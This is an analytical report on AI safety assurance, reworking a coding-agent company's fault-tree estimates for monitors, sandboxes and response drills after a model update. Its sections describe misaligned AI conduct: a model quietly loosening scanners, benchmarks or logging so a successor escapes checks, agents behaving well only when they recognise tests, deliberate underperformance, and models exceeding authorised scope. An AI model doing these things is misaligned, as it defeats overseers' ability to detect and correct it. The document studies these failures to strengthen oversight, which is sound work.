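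The third measurement is the time from the start of an attack until someone stops it, which includes the response to an alert as well as the alert itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the July breach, including a 27 June alert from a cybersecurity tool. False alarms still limit how OpenAI can respond. Only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

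The company's response drill measures time from the alert, so it leaves out the time the monitor takes to raise one. If the agent runs 20 commands a minute, the monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert, and review starts three minutes later, the agent will have run 360 commands before anyone looks at the problem. A more thorough monitor that takes ten minutes longer would add 200 commands without changing the drill result. After an update to either the agent or the monitor, the company should time the whole sequence, from a planted attack by the new agent to when staff cut off its access.

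## Evidence that fails together

The company can correctly measure each monitor's miss rate on its retrained agent and still get the chance of a breach wrong. Its fault tree multiplies the two miss rates, 0.1 and 0.2, to get a 2% chance that both monitors miss an attack. The 2% figure is right only if attacks that get past the chain-of-thought monitor are no harder than others for the action monitor to catch.

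The general rule for an AND gate is:

P(D and E) = P(D) × P(E | D)

P(E | D) is the chance that E happens when D has happened. If the two events are independent, P(E | D) equals P(E), and multiplying the separate probabilities is correct. Otherwise, the separate miss rates only loosely limit the combined one. If the monitors never miss the same attack, 0% of attacks get past both. If the action monitor misses everything that the chain-of-thought monitor misses, 10% do. With the same test results, an attempt's chance of success could therefore be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.9 in 10,000.

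Safety engineers look for single causes that can defeat several defences. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the civil aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. It gives the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as an egregious example of poor hazard analysis, because nobody had dealt properly with the effects of a fault in one sensor.

### Shared causes in AI evidence

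A monitor is often built on a model from the same family as the one it watches, with much of the same training. If both models learned to treat a dangerous command as harmless, the agent may run it and the monitor may let it pass. This problem is most severe with copies of one model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way. If the coding-agent company lets one copy of its agent review another copy's code, the reviewer's approval adds much less assurance than a second engineer's would.

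Evaluations can also be wrong for the same reason. The company's capability evaluation and its containment red-team both depend on getting the agent to hack as well as it can. If the testers use prompts that suited the old agent but not the new one, both results will look too reassuring. A model that deliberately does badly on tests would have the same effect.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case chose not to publish numerical scores for the strength of its evidence, partly because the tests overlapped. Counting overlapping tests separately can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose each independent test doubles the odds that a model lacks situational awareness. If DeepMind's 11 tests were all independent, they would multiply the odds by 2,048. If they amounted to three independent tests, as the reviewers' count suggests, they would multiply the odds by only eight.

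A gain in capability can weaken the inability, containment and monitoring claims at once. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that retraining has made its agent much more capable. The table shows the company's estimates with and without such a gain.

| Estimate | No large gain (80% likely) | Large gain (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is capable of a severe breach | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
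| Sandbox fails | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Company fails to stop the attempt | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.069 |
| Attempt succeeds, per 10,000 | 0.25 | 26.1 | 5.4 |

The averages in the first three rows are the same as the old agent's estimates. Multiplying them gives 1.38 in 10,000 again, but the true average is 5.4 in 10,000, above the company's limit of 5. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case where the agent has improved and every defence is weaker. This makes the capability evaluation even more useful, because its result also changes what the company should believe about the sandbox and the monitors.

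### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long had to allow for backup systems that fail together. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables its backup. If Q is the component's total probability of failure and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that two identical components both fail is approximately:

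βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and has an identical backup. If the two failed independently, both would fail once in a million demands. If 10% of failures have a common cause that disables both pumps, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, so the backup makes the system ten times more reliable instead of a thousand times. Reducing each pump's separate faults would barely help, because almost all double failures come from the common cause.

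Plant engineers can estimate β from maintenance records, but the company has no comparable records of attacks that got past its monitors. The two monitors also have different miss rates, so a single β doesn't fit both. Instead, the company can add the shared cause to its fault tree as a separate basic event.

Suppose 5% of attacks use a technique that neither monitor recognises, while the overall miss rates stay at 10% and 20%. On the remaining 95% of attacks, the chain-of-thought monitor misses 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%, and the action monitor misses 0.15 / 0.95, or 15.8%. The chance that both miss an attack is then:

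0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 = 0.058

This is almost three times the original 0.02. The chance that the company fails to stop an attempt rises from 0.069 to 0.105, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1.38 to 2.1 in 10,000.

If the shared cause were certain to occur, 20 in 10,000 attempts would succeed, compared with a baseline of 2.1. The shared cause therefore has a risk achievement worth of 20 / 2.1, or 9.5. In the same tree, the figure is 2.3 for the chain-of-thought monitor's separate failures and 1.4 for the action monitor's. The shared cause matters as much as a late response by staff, because either alone would let an agent that has left the sandbox continue.

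The method based on plausible increases also ranks the shared cause high, behind only the capability evaluation. If the monitors' misses overlapped completely, the old tree's estimate would rise by 1.5 in 10,000. That is slightly more than the increase from doubling the company's estimate for the sandbox, and more than the increase from raising the chain-of-thought monitor's miss rate to 0.4. Among the monitoring tests, the company should therefore first check whether the two monitors miss the same cases.

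The check takes little extra work if the company runs both monitors on the same attacks by the new agent and keeps the result for each attack. With 100 attacks and miss rates of 10% and 20%, the company would expect two shared misses if the monitors were independent and about six with the shared cause. If the monitors were independent, six or more shared misses would occur in about one test in 250. Four or more would occur in about one in nine, so detecting weaker dependence would require a larger test.

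The result also affects the company's rule for releasing the agent before the red team finishes. If the monitor test confirmed the old miss rate, the rule allowed a capability estimate of up to 0.18, even with the sandbox estimate doubled to 0.04. With the shared cause included, those figures give a 7.6 in 10,000 chance of success, well over the limit. To stay within the limit, the capability estimate could be no higher than about 0.12.

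Monitors can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any monitor to catch. Suppose two unrelated monitors each miss 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of attacks get past both, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 1%. A new agent that uses hard attacks more often would raise both monitors' miss rates.

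### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because they may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

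| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer was associated with an increase in agreement of about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on HELM, but it explained only a small part of the agreement between models. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that buys a monitor from another developer may therefore benefit less than it hopes.

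More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. If the pattern continues, replacing both monitors with better models could lower each one's miss rate while increasing the share of misses they have in common.

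Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. The effect was often stronger for models from the same developer. A monitor that shares its agent's mistakes poses a similar problem. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and grader against known correct answers. This also applies to the company, which would have to repeat the check whenever either model changed.

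The fault tree needs the rate at which both monitors are wrong, which these results don't provide. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, but a monitor that decides whether to raise an alarm has only one way to miss an attack. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring how often models fail together. All 37 models failed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test. Even if every model had failed 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. Some of the 160 may have been unusually hard or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so the count doesn't show that the models shared a flaw.

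*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The failure of majority voting is less worrying for monitors, because the company acts on an alarm from either one. An attack is missed only if both monitors fail, so the rate at which all the models failed together is more relevant. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and all 15 failed on the other 1.6%, or about one in 60. If each had failed half the questions independently, all 15 would have failed on about one in 33,000. Adding monitors can reduce misses, but by much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, and each extra monitor adds false alarms. None of these studies tested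 monitors on attacks, so the company has to measure how often its own monitors miss the same attacks.

### How a model can weaken its successor's defences

Failures can also be connected across model versions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes "precursor pathways", in which a model already in use weakens safeguards that its successor later exploits. The old model can do this without causing visible harm, and the damage may not matter until months or years later.

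In one example, a misaligned model helps maintain the developer's security tools. It changes a search pattern so that a code scanner skips certain files, or it slightly loosens the scoring rule of a safety benchmark. Reviewers approve the change because it is small and they have come to trust the model's work. The developer then tests the successor with the weakened scanner or benchmark. In another example, the model adds an exception to a logging system, which creates a gap that no one can detect from the logs.

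The reviewers rate the plausibility of such deliberate sabotage as low to moderate, but rising. They consider a second route, which needs no bad intent, highly plausible without strong oversight. As a model does good work, staff give it more autonomy and check it less, until they no longer understand the systems well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The response drill could go out of date this way, because staff who once knew which process to stop might have to ask the agent.

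Results that depend on a scoring rule or sandbox carry over only if nobody has weakened it since the last test, and the agent that writes the company's code could have weakened it. Before relying on the old containment result, the company should list the agent's changes to the sandbox, monitors, logs and test software. People should review the most important changes, because another copy of the agent might approve them for the same reason the first one made them.

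The company can also keep a copy of the old agent and rerun it whenever it tests a new one. For example, the action monitor might have missed 20 of 100 recorded attacks in the first test but appear to miss only ten now. If neither the recordings nor the monitor has changed, the scoring probably has. The company would need a stored copy of the original test software to find out how the scoring changed. This check can't reveal a flaw that was already in the first test.

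### Combining different lines of evidence

Developers can't remove every shared cause, but they can support a claim with evidence that would fail for different reasons. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. For example, they might support a claim about a reactor's shutdown software with both statistical testing and a mathematical proof. If the test cases were unrealistic, the proof could still hold.

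Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed a two-legged argument of this kind mathematically in 2007. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level, which is useful but less than one might expect if the legs were independent. If each leg alone would leave 10% doubt, multiplying the doubts gives 1%, while cutting 10% to a third leaves more than 3%. Both legs may rely on the same assumption, such as that the specification of what the software should do is correct. If there is a 5% chance that a necessary shared assumption is false, adding more legs that rely on it can't bring the doubt below 5%.

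Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a wholly favourable second leg can leave less confidence than the first leg alone. This could happen with a silent monitor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company's logging is broken, in which case the monitor raises no alarms. If the logging works, false alarms are common enough that a week without any alarm has only a 2% chance. After such a week, the chance that the logging is broken is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 72%. The absence of alarms therefore undermines any other result that came from the same logs, even though it looks like good news about the agent.

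A current assessment at OpenAI combines several lines of evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- training did not reward it;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out;
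- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can subvert its developer without revealing its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use are weaker evidence, unless testers can detect subversion from the model's actions alone. The claim about training depends less on the fourth, because Apollo can examine training data and rewards without relying on the model's written reasoning. If an update reduces monitorability, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, a developer should re-examine the second and third claims as well as the fourth.

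The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend supplementing tests of the model with evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. This could include records of who approved a change and whether staff had time to review it. Such evidence would still be useful if a model had learned to behave well in tests, though it wouldn't show how the model behaves outside them.

### OpenAI's case for layered protection

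OpenAI argued in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 post, that layers of protection reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. The layers include alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. Taken literally, the claim is modest and probably true, since a second safeguard helps as long as it stops some attacks that the first one misses. But that doesn't establish how much the second safeguard helps, and only a strong form of independence would justify multiplying the layers' failure rates.

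OpenAI has one public example in favour of layering defences. Its monitors caught the model that reached the internet during training in September. Containment had failed because of a DNS misconfiguration, a fault in the system that finds internet addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But with one success in one known case, the true detection rate could be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident had no misalignment monitors. If a developer leaves out monitors because it trusts a sandbox, both defences depend on the same judgement about the sandbox.

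Some monitoring layers depend on earlier ones instead of backing them up. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes an OpenAI monitoring system that passes cases from activation probes to a reviewer model and then to an investigative agent. A case generally has to get through each stage to reach the next. If each stage independently drops 10% of the genuine cases it receives, the system misses about 27% of them. Three independent monitors that each miss 10%, but can each raise an alarm alone, would together miss only 0.1%. In a fault tree, the sequential stages meet at an OR gate because a miss at any stage is enough to lose the case.

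Shared misses do less harm in this arrangement. If all three stages missed the same 10% of cases, the system would miss 10% instead of the 27% expected if their misses were independent. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity can reveal cases that the probes missed and the reviewer caught, but not cases that both missed. To find those, OpenAI would have to plant known attacks. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, so there is one fewer stage that can miss a case.

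The table lists evidence that could support a claim of independence, and whether it would remain valid after an update to the model.

| Evidence | What it shows | Does it remain valid for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each attack from two safeguards tested on the same attacks | How often both fail | No, because the new model may use attacks that both miss |
| Tests that begin after one safeguard has failed | Whether the others still work | No, if the model's behaviour affects them |
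| A list of the models, data, logs and staff that safeguards share | Where a common cause could arise | Yes, if the list is current, though the new model may share more with its monitor |
| A physical barrier, such as a network with no outside connection | That one defence doesn't depend on detecting misbehaviour | Mostly, but a more capable model may find another route |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that developers test safeguards both separately and together. Combined tests can reveal weaknesses that arise even when each safeguard works correctly alone. They also measure joint failure directly, so developers don't have to assume that safeguards fail independently. OpenAI's November post describes evaluating its combined protections at each stage of a model's life, which is the right kind of test. How much this evaluation supports the claim depends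 on how many attempts the attacker made, how hard it tried and whether it was the new model.

Testing the sandbox and the response to an attack together can require a very large number of attempts. The company estimates that a capable agent would get through both 0.02 × 0.069, or 0.138%, of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need about 2,200 full attempts without a success. A more practical test is to place the new agent outside the sandbox in a replica of the network and count how often the monitors and staff stop it. If the true failure rate is near 7%, a few hundred trials would give a reasonable estimate. If the testers use attacks that have already beaten a sandbox, the test would also show whether skill at escaping tends to come with skill at evading the monitors.

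Developers sometimes relax one safeguard because another is strong, which creates a further dependence between them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example that a model with better alignment might need fewer access restrictions. If an update then makes the model less aligned, the developer loses that protection and has already given up some of the restrictions that would have limited the damage. Developers should therefore retest early any result that justified relaxing a safeguard, and restore that safeguard until the new result is in.

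## Evidence that holds only in its test setting, and how to test whether it carries over

Even a new result can mislead the company about its retrained agent, because a score describes a model in one test setting. The score can change a lot with the harness, the scoring rule or the model's awareness of the test, even if the weights stay the same.

### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, differed between two test harnesses in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider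 Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort under the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved a game, the adapter was about 3.66 times as fast. A new harness could therefore undermine the company's response drill by making the agent work faster than the top speed assumed in the drill.

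Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one, so the like-for-like gap was 55 points, not 92. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made this mistake.

The size of the gap also depends on which harness both models use. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining reasoning and turning on compaction, using Sol as its example. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would score about 23%, and Astra would lead by about 77 points under the richer harness. A developer that must change harness during an update should run the old version under both harnesses, then rely mainly on the comparison that matches how it will use the new model.

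Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. A developer that counted cheating as failure for one version and as success for the next could mistake the change of rule for a large gain in capability. Even a consistent rule can mislead if the new version cheats more often, so it is safer to report the horizon under each rule and, separately, the rate of cheating.

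### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change between versions too. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 10% of the runs it takes to be real work and never in the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see it overstep in 9.8% of runs. If further training raises recognition to 20.6%, that falls to 7.9%. The agent appears to have improved by about a fifth, although it behaves just as badly in real work.

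The company could compare only the runs in which neither version shows signs of recognising the test. But testers usually look for those signs in the reasoning a model writes out, and a new version may write out less, as Astra does. The company could also run tests built from real tasks, which are harder to recognise, alongside the artificial ones to see whether the agent behaves differently.

Two tests of whether models stay within their authorised scope ranked Sol and Astra in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more often than Sol. The tests set different tasks and measured different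 things, so the results don't contradict each other. Astra might have recognised OpenAI's test because the incident was public, but the difference in tasks could be enough to explain the reversal. Either way, a developer couldn't assume that Astra's advantage over Sol in OpenAI's test would carry over to the institute's simulations.

### Which links an update reopens

Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether evidence about observed cases justifies a claim about particular unobserved ones. In Goodman's example, every emerald examined so far fits the claim that emeralds are green. Each also fits the claim that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations don't determine which claim to extend to the next emerald.

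The company would see clean test results if its agent always stayed within its permissions, but also if the agent did so only when it recognised a test. Running more tests of the same kind won't show which is true. The company has to vary the feature it suspects the agent uses to recognise a test, or sample the work the agent will really do.

To see how widely a result holds, Reynolds describes the test and the intended use in five fields. A mismatch in any field shows where the argument needs more evidence. The table applies these fields to the old containment result.

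| Field | In the old red-team test | An update that breaks the match |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The old agent and the engineers, attacking the sandbox | Retraining the agent |
| Population, or the rule for which cases count | Escape routes open at the time | Adding a web browser |
| Conditions | The attackers' prompts, tools and time | Letting the agent work for days |
| Outcome | Whether an attacker got out | Extending the claim to data leaks |
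| Period | The version and dates of the test | Relying on the result for a later release |

Reynolds uses the example of an imaginary law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos. The firm's argument has several steps, from benchmark questions to draft memos, from drafts to memos that a lawyer has reviewed, and from the current system to later versions. When the model changes, the firm has to re-establish the steps that depend on what the model writes. It can keep its reference answers, which take a lot of work to produce because two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each of 400 requests.

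Even when all five fields match, evidence about an unchanged part of the process may not carry over. Reynolds gives the case of lawyers who catch 90% of defective drafts on average but are better at spotting invented citations than missing ones. Suppose they catch 98% of invented citations and 58% of missing ones, and 80% of the old model's defects are invented citations. If only 20% of the new model's defects are invented citations, the same lawyers following the same instructions will catch 66% of its defects. The firm can predict this drop from the new mix of defects if it has a separate catch rate for each kind. Otherwise, it has to repeat the review study.

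### How AI evidence ages

Published research often tests models older than those in service. Iacono audited 40 studies published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report. For each, he recorded the newest model tested, how long before publication it had been released, whether the developer of any tested model had already released a successor, and whether the researchers had repeated any of their tests on a successor.

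The newest model tested in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Even in a journal article that appeared three days after acceptance, the newest model was about 287 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family had a newer version by publication. Only three studies had clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a successor.

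The audit has other limits besides its hand-picked sample. Iacono coded the studies alone and used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to help find them and check dates. He measured only calendar age, not how many newer versions had come out or how much the surrounding tools had changed.

He expects claims about what a current model can do, and about how a product refuses requests or uses tools, to be the most sensitive to a new release. Patterns of error may persist even when scores change, and findings about people and institutions often last longer. For the coding-agent company, that would put the capability evaluation near the top of the list of evidence to re-establish and the response drill near the bottom.

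For claims that are important and likely to change, Iacono proposes a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases chosen in advance and rerun on the successor model. It should include the cases most likely to overturn the conclusion, such as borderline cases, difficult items, known failures and safety-critical examples. He sets no standard percentage of cases to rerun, because the right size depends on the task and the stakes. Nobody has validated the method, and he leaves open whether a small set can predict the results of a full rerun.

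### A carry-over test, step by step

The company could use such a sentinel subset to decide whether an update needs another three-week red-team exercise. Suppose it has fine-tuned its agent to write better documentation and wants to carry over the old containment result. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the sentinel subset and write down the decision rule before anyone tests the new version.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same harness, time limits and scoring.
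3. Check whether the new version could be worse by more than an amount set in advance.
4. Carry the old result over if the new version passes, and widen the testing if it doesn't.

The tasks should be near the limit of the old agent's ability. If it comes nowhere near succeeding at any of them, a much better agent may also fail them all, and the test would miss the improvement. The company therefore builds 100 copies of its sandbox, each with one protection weakened. The old agent escapes from ten of them. The company decides to accept an increase in the escape rate of up to ten percentage points, and to repeat the whole exercise if the new agent ever escapes from the sandbox with all its protections intact.

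Reynolds gives a template for the decision rule. The imaginary law firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3% in reviewed memos. Its claim is supported if the 95% upper limit on the true rate is below 3%, defeated if the lower limit is above 3%, and otherwise unresolved. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper limit of 2.35%, which supports the claim. Two defects give an upper limit of 3.11%, which leaves it unresolved. Eighteen defects give a lower limit of 5.90%, which defeats it. Since a single extra defect can change the verdict, the firm should check that the test is large enough before starting it.

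The coding-agent company is comparing two versions on the same tasks, so it needs a limit on the difference between them. Let n be the number of tasks, g the number from which only the new agent escapes, and h the number from which only the old agent does. An approximate 95% upper limit on the increase is:

(g − h)/n + 1.645 × √(g + h − (g − h)²/n) / n

Suppose the new agent escapes from 12 copies, including five that had held the old agent. Three copies that the old agent escaped from now hold the new one. The observed increase is two points and the upper limit is 6.6, so the new agent passes. With different tasks for each agent, the same totals would have given an upper limit of 9.3 points. Using the same tasks is more precise because it removes differences in difficulty. The formula is rough with so few changed results, so an exact calculation would be safer.

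If the company had allowed an increase of only five points, this result would have been unresolved, and the new agent would have needed about 240 tasks with the same pattern of results to pass. The company should decide in advance how many tasks to add and use a stricter threshold to allow for the second attempt. If it kept adding tasks until the new agent passed, the chance of wrongly passing a bad update would rise above 5%.

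If the old and new agents each escaped from ten copies, but a completely different ten, the average would be unchanged even though the new agent had found ten new ways out. Reynolds cites evidence that changes can cancel out like this. In 32 comparisons, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions typically moved by an average of 6.8 points. The red team should look at every copy that only the new agent escaped from, even if that agent passes overall.

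A comparison also doesn't reveal failures that both versions share, so the company still needs a limit on total failures. To catch gradual drift, it should compare each new agent with the last one that went through a full red-team exercise, not with the previous version.

If the sentinel subset never changes, engineers may start tuning the agent to it, or its tasks may end up in the agent's training data. The company should keep some tasks hidden and replace a few after each full exercise. It can also use those exercises to check whether passing the subset has correctly predicted that the red team would find nothing new.

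### What zero failures can show

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test finds no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 300 trials, that limit falls to 1.0%. For larger tests, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. Astra's 0% on OpenAI's scope test would therefore be weak evidence if it came from 30 trials and much stronger evidence if it came from 300.

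The trials also have to be independent. If the company runs 30 tasks ten times each and the agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the company learns little more than it would from running each task once. The limit for new tasks is then closer to 9.5% than to 1.0%.

If an agent recognises a random share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate has to be divided by 1 − a. After 300 clean trials, an agent that recognises 20.6% of tests could still misbehave at a rate of up to 1.25%, which is not much higher than the limit for one that recognises none. If it recognises 90%, the limit is almost 10%. But an agent probably wouldn't recognise tests at random. If it recognised exactly those that gave it a chance to misbehave, a clean record of any length would show nothing about its behaviour in real work.

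### How much the old version's record can count

Collecting all the safety evidence again seems wasteful when the old agent has a long clean record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much of an old system's record an assessor can safely use when judging its replacement. Their typical case is a reactor's protection software, and they measure its reliability by the probability that it fails when called upon.

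The assessor must state two beliefs before testing. The first is about the old system, for example 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old. The method then uses the least favourable combination of failure rates that fits these beliefs, so the assessor doesn't have to invent a probability for every possible failure rate.

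Let p be the limit on the old system's failure rate, α the doubt about that limit, and c the confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, and if c is greater than α, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is:

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

With p at 0.001, α at 0.01 and c at 0.9, this is 11.1%. Most of that comes from the remaining doubt, because the assessor has not ruled out a new system that always fails. The table shows how the figure changes as the new system passes tests. For comparison, the last column gives the figure obtained by ignoring the old system and starting with every failure rate equally likely.

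| Tests passed without failure | Worst case, using the old record | Tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps a lot after ten tests but adds almost nothing after 1,000. Beyond that, it keeps the worst-case estimate from falling below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that, or that the new one was better than the old. To get a lower estimate, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system was much more reliable. If the assessor gives a 50% chance that it had no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst-case estimate down to 0.0037%.

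Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can't safely reuse their beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one. Updating those beliefs with the new test results gives an estimate that is too optimistic, because the new system could be exactly as good as the old one if the old one was excellent, and only slightly better if it was poor. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, this method gives an expected rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million.

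A longer clean record for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers an assessor who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs. Without an earlier version, the assessor would need to see 75.5 million clean runs. In most of the paper's examples, the number of new runs needed falls as the old version's record grows from 10 million to a billion runs, but rises again without limit as the record grows much longer. A record that long makes it very likely that the old version was extremely reliable, but the assessor's stated beliefs still allow the new version to be unreliable in exactly that case.

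The results depend heavily on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified it in practice. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for software changed only by bug fixes, since fixes more often help than harm. Their results also apply to an unchanged system that moves to a new environment, if the assessor has some confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. That belief proved wrong in their example, in which engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket on Ariane 5. The coding-agent company would rely on the same kind of belief if it opened its existing agent to outside contractors.

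### Where these assumptions fail for AI models

The method assumes that the tests represent real use and that every demand has the same independent chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use the same model of failures to predict software's future reliability. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the worst-case approach to tests that may not be independent. This extension would help the company with repeated or similar tasks, but not with an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

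Suppose the agent recognises every test and always passes. The company would see 10,000 clean results whether the agent failed in real use 1% of the time or 50%. It would therefore have no reason to change its beliefs, and the worst case in the table would stay at 11.1%. If the company applied the formula as usual, it would get 0.1% and underestimate the worst case by a factor of 100.

Confidence that the new version is no worse is also harder to justify for a language model. A programmer who fixes a known bug usually leaves most of the program alone, whereas retraining can change any behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra's worse honesty shows that the change can be for the worse. The company also couldn't get below the floor by claiming that its old agent might have been faultless, because that is plausible for a short program that shuts down a reactor but hardly for a model that writes code on request.

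The old agent's service record avoids part of the problem because it comes from real work. However, it includes only failures that somebody noticed. If the agent completed 1,000 tasks with no known violation, and the company would have noticed any violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the company would have noticed only half of the violations, the rate could be as high as 0.6%.
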